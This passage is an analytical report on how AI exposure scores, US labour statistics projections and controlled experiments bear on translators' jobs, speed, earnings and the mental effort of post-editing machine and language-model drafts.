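Newspapers and websites quickly turned these rankings into predictions. TechSpot reported Microsoft's study under the headline *These are the jobs that are most likely to be automated*, which the study's data can't support, though the article itself more carefully described jobs whose core tasks match what AI can do. Fortune reported that professionals saw the list as showing the careers "most at risk", translators among them, and included Microsoft's warning that a high score doesn't automatically doom a job. AI Job Watch mixes the different kinds of score. Its page for interpreters and translators shows Frey and Osborne's 38% beside an AI exposure of 95 out of 100 and gives a "risk score" of 48. The page also calls projected job growth of 1.7% over ten years "strong" and suggests three careers to move to.

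The researchers had warned against treating exposure to AI as a prediction of job losses. Felten and colleagues chose the word "exposure" because it leaves open whether AI replaces workers or helps them. Eloundou and colleagues call their measure a proxy for economic impact and say it doesn't distinguish technology that displaces labour from technology that augments it. Tomlinson and colleagues go further and call it a mistake to conclude that jobs will disappear where the chatbot itself performs many of an occupation's activities. Their example is the cash machine, which took over a core task of bank tellers. Banks could then run branches more cheaply and opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose.

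Microsoft's follow-up, *Applicability vs. job displacement*, says that the study "does not draw any conclusions about jobs being eliminated" and that a job is far more than a collection of tasks. The study's original subtitle described it as measuring the "occupational implications" of AI, but a later version has "applicability" instead. Microsoft sells Copilot and has an interest in presenting it as a helper, but it is right on this point, because translators' hours depend on prices, demand and how many texts clients will publish unchecked, and the scores don't measure any of these.

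The journalists' reading had some basis. People care about exposure because of what it might do to jobs, and Eloundou and colleagues put "labor market impact potential" in their subtitle. They also described a possible path to full automation in which AI first assists workers and jobs become more precarious, with writers becoming freelancers, as many translators were long before language models.

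### What the scores leave out

The people who labelled the tasks for Eloundou and colleagues knew language models well from reviewing outputs for OpenAI, but they mostly didn't know the jobs, and often didn't even know which occupation an activity belonged to. The study acknowledges this and says that good labels would require people who do the work. A translator might have pointed out that drafting a sentence is often quicker than finding out what the author meant by it.

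The rubric's definition of equal quality is a more serious problem for translation. Quality is equal if the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. A client who can't read the translation won't notice a wrong dose in a medicine leaflet, so the task could count as done equally well in half the time.

The rubric also measures time savings from the wrong starting point. By 2023 most translators already had neural machine translation, and one quoted by Michigan Public (2024) says that translators and interpreters had been working AI into their routines since about 2016. To halve the time of someone who already post-edits, a language model would have to be twice as fast as a dedicated engine plus a human. The rubric rates booking a table as E2 rather than E1 because reservation software already exists and a language model might add nothing to it. By the same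 reasoning, translating text should have been doubtful too, but the rubric lists it as a clear case of E1.

All the indices also put translators and interpreters in one category. On O*NET, seven of the ten sample job titles are for interpreters. Live interpreting is listed as a core task with an importance of 93 out of 100, while rewriting written material in another language, translators' main work, is a supplemental task with an importance of 68. Eighty per cent of the workers surveyed have face-to-face discussions every day, which is unlikely to be true of freelancers who translate manuals at home. A single score can therefore be too low for translators and too high for sign language interpreters.

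Eloundou and colleagues give every task the same weight in the table where interpreters and translators rank first. Guiding tourists therefore counts as much as following the ethical codes that protect confidential information, which is the most important task on the O*NET list. Tomlinson and colleagues weight activities by importance, but no index accounts for the consequences of mistakes. In the O*NET survey, 51% of the workers said that an uncorrected mistake would usually be extremely serious, and another 36% said fairly serious. A model can still draft the text when the stakes are high, but the client is more likely to pay for a person to check it.

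Some errors run in the other direction, and the old scores for written translation are probably too low by now. Current models read whole documents, so the 2,000-word limit no longer rules out any task, and some work that needed special software in 2023 now needs only a chat window. Tomlinson and colleagues say that models have improved dramatically since their 2024 data.

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, merged the indices from Eloundou's and Tomlinson's teams with the earlier index by Felten and his co-authors, which counts all ten uses of AI, and two others, one based on use of Anthropic's Claude. It ranked occupations within each index, took the median rank separately for the three theoretical indices and the two based on actual use, and sorted the occupations into four groups from "low" to "very high". Merging can average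 out the oddities of a single index but not the faults the indices share, and the Bureau notes that all five treat a job as a bundle of independent parts. It adds that a category is not a forecast of employment, wages or replacement.

### The Bureau's projections

According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics extend past trends ten years ahead, assuming that technology will advance about as fast as it has before. They adjust for new technology only where the evidence is convincing, and even then conservatively. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) illustrates the approach with case studies of occupations, based on what was known by June 2024. The Bureau calls the uncertainty about AI "very high" and says its figures describe what would happen under stated assumptions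 rather than what will happen.

Michigan Public reported that, by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count, jobs for translators and interpreters increased by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018. Nearly all of that decade came before neural engines were in wide use. Slator reported in 2018 that the Bureau expected 18% growth by 2026, compared with 7% for all occupations. In April 2025, Slator reported that the 2023–33 edition forecast 2% growth, down from 3% the year before. O*NET's *Colorado Employment Trends* gives the national figures for the next edition, and the Bureau gives the latest.

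| Projection period | Jobs at the start | Jobs projected at the end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–26 | 68,200 | 80,300 | 18% |
| 2023–33 | 78,300 | 80,100 | 2% |
| 2024–34 | 75,300 | 76,600 | 2% |
| 2025–35 | 73,900 | 75,400 | 2% |

The last two editions again project 2% growth, but each starts from fewer jobs than the one before. The 75,400 jobs projected for 2035 are about as many as there were in 2024, and 2,900 fewer than in 2023. Expected openings have also fallen, from 7,500 a year to 6,900 and then 6,000. Nearly all of these come from people retiring or changing occupation. Over the ten years to 2035, the Bureau expects about 60,000 openings but only 1,500 additional jobs.

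The projected 2% growth is close to the 3% expected for all occupations and better than the zero growth expected for media and communication workers, the group that includes translators. But much of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' explanation for the growth relates to interpreting. It cites a diverse population, globalisation, military and security needs, and video relay services, which let deaf people make calls through a sign language interpreter. It mentions AI only in connection with translators and localisation specialists.

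The projected 2% rise for the two occupations together is therefore compatible with a steep fall in translators' jobs. If translators held 40% of the jobs and lost a fifth of them, while interpreters' jobs grew by 17%, the total would still rise by about 2%. These figures are hypothetical because the Bureau doesn't publish the split.

The Bureau has also barely changed the sentence explaining why AI won't do more damage. In both the 2023–33 edition, as quoted by Slator, and the current one, it says that computers can't yet match human translators "in most cases". This now looks out of date for written text, because the human lead in the WMT tests has become so small. If full automation is still unsuitable for many jobs, the better reasons are difficult material, responsibility and the consequences of mistakes.

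### Which forecasts can be scored already

The 2016–26 projection has one year left to run and will almost certainly prove too high. Even growth would have brought the occupation to about 79,100 jobs in 2025, but there were only 73,900. That is about half the growth expected by then, and reaching the target would take another 6,400 jobs in a single year. In 2023 the count was 78,300, about 1,600 above an even path. Employment was therefore ahead of the forecast after seven years in which neural machine translation spread across the industry, and fell behind it within the next two.

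This doesn't show that language models were responsible. Michigan Public notes that the Bureau changed how it collects occupational data after 2018, which makes comparisons across that year less reliable. The projections also exclude the business cycle by design, and US public budgets for language services were under pressure in 2025.

Employment has so far fallen short of both projections the Bureau published after ChatGPT's release. The Bureau projected 1,800 more jobs between 2023 and 2033, but the count fell by 4,400 in the first two years. It projected 1,300 more between 2024 and 2034, but the count fell by 1,400 in the first year. Growth could still return, and one or two years are too few to judge a ten-year projection, but these early shortfalls are what one would expect from a method that assumes technology will advance at its past pace.

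Frey and Osborne's 38% can only be judged together with their estimates for many other occupations, because a 38% chance is compatible with either outcome for a single occupation. The Chicago Fed, the US central bank's branch in Chicago, made a similar comparison for 2019 to 2024, grouping occupations by older estimates of automation risk. Employment fell on average in the high- and moderate-risk groups and rose in the low-risk group, but every group included occupations with large gains and large losses. The older estimates were therefore somewhat useful for predicting average changes across groups of occupations, but not very useful for advising a translator.

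The exposure indices aren't predictions about jobs, so employment figures can't refute them. The claim behind the 50% threshold is easier to test. Halving the time a task takes means doubling the speed, a gain of 100%, but the controlled trials that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed found gains of 60% at most. Few of the tools in those trials were as good as today's, but the raters' labels seem to overstate how much the models of 2023 helped people at work.

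Microsoft's scores didn't match job losses either. The Chicago Fed found that occupations with the highest scores gained jobs overall between 2019 and 2024. This is weak evidence about translators, because most of the period came before language models were in wide use and large occupations dominate the total. Customer service representatives, seventh on Microsoft's list, number about 2.9 million, while the same data include some 52,000 interpreters and translators. A 2% rise in customer service jobs would more than offset the loss of every interpreter and translator job.

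## Experiments on speed, quality and earnings with machine output

Exposure scores rely on guesses about how much time a machine could save. Experimenters instead time translators and compare their work with and without a machine draft. Plitt and Masselot did this in 2010, and Green, Heer and Manning in 2013, when the drafts still came from phrase-based statistical systems. Even then, post-editing the drafts was faster than translating from scratch.

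In the trials reviewed in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023), neural engines increased translators' speed by very different amounts. In 2018, Toral, Wieling and Way timed translators on a novel and found that a neural draft raised their speed from 503 to 685 words an hour, a gain of 36%. A year later, Läubli and colleagues tested banking and finance texts and found a gain of 60% from German into French, but only 9% from German into Italian. One reason for such differences is how similar the two languages are, according to DivEMT, a 2022 study cited in *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025).

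### Thirteen language models

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ran the largest experiment with language models. It recruited 300 professional translators through the freelance sites Freelancer and Fiverr, a third each to translate from English into Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. Over 70% had at least three years' experience. Each translated one short text without any software, then five more with either one of 13 language models or no AI, assigned at random. The texts were single paragraphs, including summaries of economics papers, a parliamentary question about a bad harvest and a passage of fiction. Three experienced translators graded every translation on a seven-point scale. Participants received $10 for the whole set and a $2 bonus for each text with an average grade of six or more.

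Translating a text took 601 seconds on average without AI and 414 seconds with any of the models, which is 31% less time, or 45% more text per hour. Only 108 of the 1,500 translations were done without AI, so the true time saving could plausibly be between about 14% and 48%. The average grade was 4.71 with AI and 4.51 without. That difference could be due to chance, but it becomes statistically significant once Merali adjusts for language and text.

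The comparison between models uses the other 1,392 translations. Merali ranked the models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, which is a rough guide to their strength. For every tenfold increase in compute, translators needed 12.3% less time, their grades rose by 0.25 points (0.18 standard deviations), and they earned 16.1% more per minute. Most of the extra earnings came from speed. Pay per text didn't depend on time, so taking 12.3% less time would by itself raise earnings per minute by about 14%.

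These averages are a poor guide to any one translator's results. Differences in compute explain less than half a per cent of the variation in earnings per minute, and compute, language and text together explain only about 10%. The models also covered little more than a hundredfold range of compute, ending with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer systems have long overtaken. Better drafts have probably saved more time since then, but the savings can't keep growing indefinitely, because a translator still has to read the source and the draft. A follow-up with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), covers consulting, data analysis and management tasks.

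Merali's comparison group worked without a machine draft, so translators who already post-edit the output of a dedicated translation engine should expect a smaller gain from a language model than the study found.

### Did weaker translators gain more?

Merali reports that lower-skilled translators gained over four times as much from stronger models as higher-skilled ones. "Lower-skilled" here means slower than the median on the first, unaided text, so the group includes careful translators as well as struggling ones. For every tenfold increase in compute, the slower half saved about 90 seconds a text and the faster half about 21 seconds, which Merali gives as savings of 21.1% and 4.9%.

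Both percentages appear to use the whole sample's average time as their base. Merali's regression implies that the slow half needed about ten minutes a text and the fast half about four. Relative to each group's own time, the savings were closer to 15% for the slow half and 9% for the fast half. Slow translators therefore saved a larger share of their time, but less than twice as large, and the saving for fast translators is too small to distinguish from zero. Merali doesn't report whether the slow group's grades also improved more.

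If stronger models narrow the gap in speed, they could bring more people into the occupation and push rates down, as Autor and Thompson's model predicts when machines take over expert tasks.

### Ninety million words at one agency

Experimental tasks are short, and participants know they are being timed. Terribile instead analysed production records from a language service company, TranslateMedia, for January 2019 to mid-June 2021. The records cover 66 million words of human translation and 24 million words of post-editing, by 879 linguists in 11 language pairs. Most of the texts were marketing. The machine drafts came from a neural engine that learned from the post-editors' corrections, and the linguists had translation memories for both kinds of work.

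Post-editors completed 66% more words an hour on average, a 40% saving in time. This is a larger gain than Merali found with newer technology, but the agency didn't assign texts at random. Its managers decided with each client which texts to post-edit, and these tended to be well structured and repetitive.

The records offer slight evidence that the post-edited texts were easier. A second linguist revised every job to the same standard, and revisers worked 38% faster on post-edited texts. Terribile suggests that the post-edited versions may have been better, perhaps because the sources were simpler, or that revisers may have taken less care over them. The timer also excluded pauses longer than two minutes, so it missed longer spells of research, which are still needed even when the draft is fluent.

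The change in speed ranged from a 130% gain for French into English to a 7% loss for English into Swedish. The French-into-English figure rests on only 88 post-edited jobs, but the Swedish one covers more than a million words. Translators' speed without post-editing may explain part of the difference. The middle half of Swedish jobs done this way ran at 780 to 2,080 words an hour, faster than in any other pair, which left little time for a machine draft to save. For English into French, the same range was 320 to 680 words an hour, and it rose to 800 to 1,610 with post-editing.

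Averages can also mislead within a single language pair. For English into Polish, post-editing appears 18% faster on average, but the whole advantage comes from 11% of the jobs, which have unusually high recorded speeds. At least one of these speeds, 9,721 words an hour, must be an error. In the other 89% of jobs, post-editors averaged 520 words an hour, compared with 544 for ordinary translation with unusually fast jobs similarly excluded.

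Individual translators' speeds also varied widely, especially in post-editing. The middle half of linguists' average speeds spanned a range of 394 words an hour when translating from scratch and 616 when post-editing. The two groups weren't identical, as only 22% of those who translated from scratch also post-edited. But one would expect a wider spread in post-editing when some people accept a reasonable sentence at once and others rewrite it.

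Some agencies try to measure the work in each job using edit distance, the share of characters that the post-editor changed, and a few base pay on it. In Terribile's data, edit distance was a poor guide to time. Its correlation with speed was −0.37 for changes to the machine's text alone and −0.19 once changes to translation memory matches were included, where −1 would mean that speed always fell as edits increased. Edit distance leaves out time spent checking text that needs no change, and a post-editor may spend five minutes confirming that a drug name is right.

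### Pointing out the errors

Software that marks doubtful words in a draft might save post-editors time. Sarti and colleagues tested this with 24 professionals, half translating from English into Italian and half into Dutch. (Another 18 prepared reference edits or assessed the results.) All 24 corrected the same medical abstracts and social media posts, which an open neural engine had translated. Some saw the plain draft, while others saw likely errors highlighted in colour. The highlights were based on software trained on human error annotations, on the engine's own uncertainty, or on changes that earlier post-editors had agreed on.

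None of the highlights made post-editors consistently faster, not even those based on human edits. Two thirds of the translators who had them took up to twice as long on medical texts as they later did without them, while the same proportion were up to three times as fast on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suspect that translators stop to check terminology when a medical term is marked, but can fix a clumsy phrase in a post within moments. Editing time depended far more on the translator and the difficulty of the sentence than on the highlights. Without those two factors, the statistical model explained 41% of the variation in editing time, down from 93%.

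Highlights did more for accuracy. Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors in the drafts, such as a reversed negation or a changed number, and translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20% more of them. But most of the translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter edits?*, added suggested corrections from a language model. Eight professionals post-edited English news and medical texts into Dutch, each of them working with plain drafts, two kinds of highlights, and highlights with suggestions. Neither speed nor overall quality differed reliably between these conditions. Six of the eight thought that the suggestions had made them faster, but the logs showed no average gain. With so few translators and a single assessor, the trial could have missed a modest improvement.

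In the study by van Tellingen and colleagues, each text contained two planted serious errors. The most striking result is that professionals fixed only 62.5% of these errors in plain post-editing, without help. They fixed 90.6% with either kind of highlight and 84.4% with suggestions. The paper's error counts don't match these percentages, but they show the same large improvement. Ordinary software would help less, because the researchers marked by hand any planted errors that the two programs had missed. The programs had found only 11 and 10 of the 16.

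More than a third of the planted serious errors got past experienced translators working without a time limit. Planted errors may be harder or easier to spot than real ones, but the result is consistent with the 2026 WMT test, where post-edited text had slightly more major errors. Average grades like Merali's can hide this problem, since a medical text with one reversed negation may otherwise read very well.

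### Drafts that change as the translator types

In interactive post-editing, the engine proposes how the sentence should continue and updates its proposal whenever the translator types something else. Briva-Iglesias (2025) recounts in *Human-centered, augmented machine translation* that users of TransType, an early system from the statistical era, worked up to 35% more slowly than without help but believed they were faster. In a 2009 trial, translators were 39% faster when correcting a fixed draft than when working interactively.

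Briva-Iglesias tried again with Lilt, a commercial tool with a newer engine. Over two weeks, 11 professionals translated complex English contracts into Spanish in 45-minute sessions. They were significantly faster with interactive suggestions than with fixed drafts, and they preferred the experience. Their translations were more fluent and equally accurate.

This result suggests that the design of the tool can matter as well as the quality of the engine. But the translators, none of whom had used the interactive method before the trial, had ten sessions with it and only three with fixed drafts, so they had far more practice with it. They had all been translating for four years or less. Nobody translated from scratch, so the trial did not measure the total gain from machine translation.

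### The pull of the draft in literary translation

A post-editor can correct every mistake and still keep wording that no translator working from scratch would have chosen. Castilho and Resende found in 2022 that post-edited literary texts were closer to the machine output than to a human translation. The same year, Guerberof-Arenas and Toral measured creativity by marking places in the source text that called for an inventive solution and recording how translators handled them. They found that translation from scratch was consistently more creative than post-editing, and concluded that the neural machine translation had constrained the post-editors.

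Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with language models and describe both studies in *Extending CREAMT*. Four literary translators worked from English into Italian on excerpts from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, which is full of invented words. Each translated one part from scratch and post-edited drafts of three others, produced by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model that the researchers had trained further on fiction.

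| Starting point | Total time (minutes) | Creativity score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 draft | 64 | 26.5% |
| Mistral draft | 87 | 24.9% |
| No draft | 116 | 25.5% |
| GPT-3.5 draft | 120 | 20.1% |

GPT-4 drafts saved translators 44% of their time with no loss of measured creativity, while GPT-3.5 drafts saved no time and had the lowest creativity score. A good draft may therefore constrain translators less than a mediocre one. But the experiment involved only four translators and one novel, so one slow session could change the ranking. The tools also allowed translators to read the text before timing began.

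The examples show how a draft can limit a translator's choices or lead the translator to invent. Translated from scratch, Atwood's "cheap do-it-yourself enlightenment handbook, Nirvana for halfwits" became a terse "manuale di auto rivelazione per gonzi" (a self-revelation manual for suckers). The post-editor who started from GPT-3.5's draft changed it heavily but kept its opening, "Una specie di manuale" (a kind of manual), and its word for enlightenment. Mistral's draft lacked an equivalent for Atwood's "pleeblands", so the post-editor had to coin one, "terre di plebelandia".

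A weakness of the creativity score is that it multiplies the rate of inventive solutions by an automatic measure of quality, and such measures can misjudge literature. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 keen readers to compare the openings of novels translated from French, Polish and Japanese. The readers saw both the published English translations and unedited versions by a chain of Anthropic and OpenAI models. They preferred the human translations, but every automatic measure the researchers tried favoured the machine ones.

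After reading long excerpts, readers chose the human version in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. When they compared short passages side by side, they clearly preferred it, choosing it in 522 of 772 comparisons. They could barely tell which version was the machine's, guessing correctly 17 times out of 30. A literary post-editor in 2026 may therefore start from a draft that many readers would accept. The machine versions varied more in quality within a book than the human ones, so much of the post-editor's work would be finding the weak passages. The study doesn't show how much a translator would have improved these texts, because nobody post-edited them.

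### Faster work at a lower rate

All these experiments leave out the market. Merali's participants kept the full benefit of working faster because the payment stayed the same whichever model they used. An agency that supplies the draft can lower the rate, and the measured speeds show how large a cut would cancel the translator's gain:

| Study | Text and languages | Change in words per hour | Rate cut that cancels the gain |
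|---|---|---|---|
| Merali | Short texts, English into three languages | +45% | 31% |
| Castaldo and colleagues, GPT-4 | Novel, English into Italian | +80% | 44% |
| Läubli and colleagues | Finance, German into French | +60% | 37% |
| Läubli and colleagues | Finance, German into Italian | +9% | 8% |
| Terribile | Agency jobs, all pairs | +66% | 40% |
| Terribile | Agency jobs, French into English | +130% | 57% |
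| Terribile | Agency jobs, English into Swedish | −7% | None |

A single discount therefore raises some translators' hourly earnings and lowers others'. If an agency with TranslateMedia's speeds cut all its post-editing rates by 40%, translators as a group would earn the same per hour as before. Those working from French into English would earn 38% more, and those working into Swedish 44% less. Within each language pair, slower post-editors would do worse than these averages.

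Trials fix the supply of work. Merali gave every participant the same number of texts, so nobody ran out of work by finishing early, as translators in the market might. Post-editing experiments also include only texts that a person will check, so they can't measure the work translators lose when a client publishes the machine's draft unedited.

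## Whether correcting machine output is less mentally demanding than translating

A translator who finishes sooner with a machine draft may still be more tired at the end of the day. Most of the experiments above measured time, which is only one of three kinds of effort that the translation scholar Hans Krings distinguished in 2001. Temporal effort is the time a post-editor spends on a text. Technical effort is the physical editing, such as deleting, inserting and moving words. Cognitive effort is the thinking needed to correct faults in the draft.

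The amount of typing a correction takes can be a poor guide to the amount of thought it takes. Suppose an English leaflet tells patients to "take one tablet biweekly", and the German draft reads "Nehmen Sie zweiwöchentlich eine Tablette ein", which means one tablet every two weeks. "Biweekly" can also mean twice a week, so the post-editor has to look for the dose elsewhere in the leaflet, check how doctors usually prescribe the drug and perhaps write to the client. If the answer is twice a week, the post-editor only replaces "zweiwöchentlich" with "zweimal wöchentlich". If the draft was right, the post-editor changes nothing, even after ten minutes of thought. Correcting a draft that calls the patient "du" throughout, when the client wants the formal "Sie", takes far more typing and hardly any thought.

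The same thing happened in the literary experiment by Castaldo and colleagues, where the GPT-3.5 drafts needed the fewest edits by their count but took almost twice as long to correct as the GPT-4 drafts, perhaps because the edits were more complex. Edit counts have other faults too. Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact*, point out that the usual count compares only the draft and the final text, so it misses the intermediate versions when someone rewrites a phrase three times. The count also depends on what people think the job is. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, translators made about 8 edits per hundred words, while experts in language technology made over ten more.

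### What the instruments record

Nobody can observe mental effort directly. Krings asked translators to say what they were thinking as they worked, but people can report only conscious thoughts, and talking interferes with the work. The translators worked about 30% faster when silent, according to the review *Eye-Tracking as a Measure of Cognitive Effort for Post-Editing of Machine Translation*.

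Most researchers now use eye-tracking. A camera records fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, on the theory that people look longer at what they find hard to process. The camera can't show what a translator is thinking about, and it loses track when the translator looks away to consult a colleague or a book. A drop in the number of fixations may also confirm only that the work went faster, since a shorter task leaves fewer of them. In the study by Moorkens and colleagues, the number of fixations on a sentence correlated strongly with the time spent on it.

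Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light, and their response is delayed. Sharon O'Brien, whose early studies made eye-tracking popular in this field, used pupil size in 2006 but by 2008 had judged it unsuitable for studying translation.

Keystroke logs show when a translator stops typing, but researchers must decide how long a gap counts as a pause. *DivEMT* (2022), which compared post-editing neural drafts with translating from scratch, used two thresholds, 0.3 seconds and one second. During a pause, the translator may be struggling with a sentence, searching for a term or reflecting. *Process visualization feedback in news translation* cites researchers who think longer pauses can be a sign of engagement rather than inefficiency. A post-editor who accepts a sentence unchanged types nothing, so the log can't show whether they checked it carefully or not at all.

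Researchers can also measure mental demand by having translators fill in questionnaires. In the best known, NASA-TLX, people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their effort, their frustration and how well they performed. Translation researchers often shorten it. *Exploring the effects of task complexity and translation anxiety* uses only mental demand, effort, performance and frustration, reverses the performance score and averages the four. This leaves out time pressure, which may matter most to a working translator. Some studies also collect ratings from people who have looked at a draft but not edited it, according to *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019). These ratings aren't very reliable. When Moorkens and colleagues had six experienced people rate how much work each sentence would need, the ratings correlated only moderately with the effort that post-editors later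 put in.

Brain measures are rarer, partly because the equipment costs more. Electrodes can record electrical activity, and scanners or light sensors on the scalp can track blood oxygen. *Functional Connectivity Signatures Underlying Simultaneous Language Translation in Interpreters and Non-Interpreters* used light sensors while people translated a written text aloud, and found that interpreters and non-interpreters both relied on a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and control. This is some evidence of where the work happens but little evidence of how tiring it is, and nobody in the study post-edited. Because no instrument captures every aspect of mental effort, *Cross linguistic cognitive load estimation via hierarchical attention in English translation education* argues for combining ratings with gaze and keystroke data.

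### Translating from scratch and correcting a draft

Krings found that post-editing generally took more mental effort than translating from scratch, whether the machine draft was good or bad, except when post-editors could not see the source text. This suggests that much of the effort came from comparing the two texts. However, the method was crude, and the engines predated phrase-based systems.

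With phrase-based drafts, by contrast, the results mostly showed that post-editing took less effort than translating from scratch. In 2015 Carl, Gutermuth and Hansen-Schirra had 24 translators work on six English texts, translating some into German from scratch and correcting Google's drafts of others. All 24 spent less time, typing and mental effort when post-editing, but they still said they preferred translating from scratch. Koglin also found less effort that year, among 14 students working into Portuguese. But in 2017 Screen found that translators working from English into Welsh paused for longer in total when they post-edited.

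Jia, Carl and Wang (2019), in *How does the post-editing of neural machine translation compare with from-scratch translation?*, ran one of the first such comparisons with a neural engine. Thirty first-year postgraduates in China worked from English into Chinese on a medicine leaflet, a dishwasher manual and brochures for Coca-Cola and Starbucks, each of about 150 words. Every text went to one half of the group to translate and to the other half to post-edit, starting from Google's output of May 2017. (Six students told to translate from scratch ran the whole text through an engine first, and the researchers threw those tasks out.)

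For the leaflet and the manual, post-editing saved more than three seconds per source word, and time spent in pauses of over a second fell by 2.24 seconds per word. For the brochures, total time didn't fall reliably, but pause time fell by 1.27 seconds per word. Jia and colleagues conclude that post-editing was less demanding for both kinds of text. The brochures are better evidence for this because their drop in pause time isn't simply a result of finishing sooner. But pauses include time spent looking up terms, and a student whose draft already has a usable term may skip the search without finding the remaining decisions any easier.

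*Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), also from the neural period, found that the difference in effort depended on how it was measured. Post-editors paused less often than people translating from scratch, which by itself suggests a much lower load. But neither the average length of their pauses nor that of the first pause in each sentence clearly changed. The paper's explanation is that post-editors must read both the source and the draft before they start typing, which may offset the help the draft gives.

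In 2023, Huang and Zhou described an emerging consensus that post-editing is faster, takes less mental effort and leaves translators less fatigued, at least in several language pairs, but said the benefits were not yet well established for languages as different as Chinese and English. Chen (2025), in *Examining cognitive load in human-machine collaborative translation*, tested that pair with 30 students and professionals, using Google's 2024 neural engine. Gaze time was about a third lower for post-editing than for translating on simple texts and a fifth lower on complex ones, and post-editors looked back at earlier words less often. These figures warrant caution because Chen says in one place that each participant did only one kind of task and in another that everyone did both.

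A meta-analysis that seems to contradict the consensus provides very little evidence about whether post-editing or translating from scratch is harder. Wang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Association Between Machine Translation Post-Editing and Post-Editors' Cognition*, pooled 193 results from 19 eye-tracking studies with 492 participants. They found a correlation of 0.47 between post-editing and cognition, which they read as a sign of higher mental engagement, but they didn't compare post-editing with translating from scratch. Their formulas also converted squared test statistics into correlations, which keeps the size of an effect but loses its direction, and 20 of the results were originally negative. Recalculating without those 20 gave a correlation of 0.43, but leaving them out can't show how they would have changed the average.

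### Language models as drafters and advisers

Research on language models has so far concentrated on other questions. In *Reading to Translate or Translating to Read?*, Zhang, Yao and Li (2026) tracked the eye movements of 26 student translators as they translated short texts between Chinese and English and post-edited others drafted by GPT-4o. They studied which kinds of words slow translators down, not whether post-editing was easier on average. In post-editing, their statistical models still predicted how long the students looked at the source, but no longer reliably predicted how long they looked at the translation. Zhang and colleagues warn against taking these weaker links as a sign that post-editors were less mentally involved, because revising may follow a different pattern from writing.

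Other experiments give post-editors suggestions from a language model. In *Measuring translation trainees' effort in AI-assisted post-editing* (Yao, Han and Li, 2025), 26 postgraduates corrected machine translations from English into Chinese, half of them with GPT-4's suggestions and reasoning. The advice saved no time and led to more editing, and eye-tracking and pause measures gave conflicting results on whether it eased the mental load. *Assistance or Distraction?* (Yao, Han and Li, 2026) found that such advice lowered the load overall, especially in light post-editing and in translation out of the native language, but raised it at certain points. The model did some of the routine work of finding faults, but translators had to think harder when deciding what to do about them.

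That is plausible, since every suggestion is more text to read and judge. Sarti and colleagues similarly found that, with plain highlights, translators took longer to edit a sentence when more of it was highlighted, possibly because they had more information to process. None of these three studies compares an AI adviser with translating from scratch, so the evidence that drafts reduce mental effort still comes mainly from phrase-based and neural engines. Current models write better first drafts, so they probably reduce the effort per sentence at least as much, but that is a guess.

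### Better drafts, harder texts, more experience

A better draft usually takes less effort to correct. In 2011 O'Brien had seven people edit 60 phrase-based machine translations from English into French, and the translations with better automatic scores drew fewer and shorter eye fixations per word. The relation seems to weaken once all the drafts are fairly good. Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* describes a 2021 experiment in which 30 professionals corrected and reviewed English–Czech output from 13 neural engines. The link between an engine's quality and the professionals' productivity was far from simple.

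The effort of correcting machine output depends more on the kind of error than on the number of errors. Daems and colleagues studied 13 professional translators and 10 students as they corrected newspaper articles that Google's phrase-based system had translated into Dutch. Incoherent passages, shifts in meaning and badly structured sentences were good indicators of effort, and different kinds of error affected different measures of it. Correcting grammar can take a lot of typing, while correcting a shift in meaning requires going back to the source text.

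Carl and his co-authors found that a complex source text added more effort to translating from scratch than to post-editing, so a draft may help most where the source is hard. In the study by Jia and colleagues, however, the brochures had better drafts than the technical texts but took more effort to post-edit, apparently because the students polished the style. Yao and colleagues found in 2025 that full post-editing demanded more of every kind of effort than light post-editing, so the effort depends on the standard the client asks for as well as on the draft.

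Experience made less difference than Daems and colleagues had expected, but none of their experienced translators had ever post-edited an entire text. The meta-analysis found no reliable effect of experience either. Most of the neural and language-model comparisons used students, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to a specialist with ten years in patents, who already knows the terms and has less to gain from seeing them in a draft.

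This research involves little time pressure. Jia and colleagues set no time limit, and neither did van Tellingen and colleagues, who told their translators to take breaks between texts. Most of the studies that Wang and colleagues pooled took place under controlled laboratory conditions, without client deadlines.

### Easier to read, harder to check

Correcting a machine draft may be less demanding than translating because the draft spares the translator most of the typing, many searches for terms and the work of finding a first wording. Jia and colleagues add that someone translating from scratch often thinks of several versions of a phrase and picks the best, while a post-editor stops once the draft's version is good enough.

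Some of the effort that post-editing saved may have been effort that improves a translation. Four evaluators gave the post-edited and from-scratch versions in the same study similar marks for accuracy and fluency, but when they chose the best version of each sentence, they picked one translated from scratch 60% of the time and a post-edited one 34%. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and the evaluators barely agreed with one another.

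One argument that correcting machine output is no less demanding than translating is that post-editors must keep two texts in mind. *Human or machine?*, a 2026 study of bias in post-editing, describes understanding the source, verifying the draft and producing the final text as demands that compete for attention. Post-editors seem to cope by neglecting the source. Several eye-tracking studies cited by Jia and colleagues found that people translating from scratch look mostly at the source, while post-editors look mostly at the translation. Nitzke and Oster found in 2016 that this neglect was especially strong in specialised texts, where a wrong term can do the most harm.

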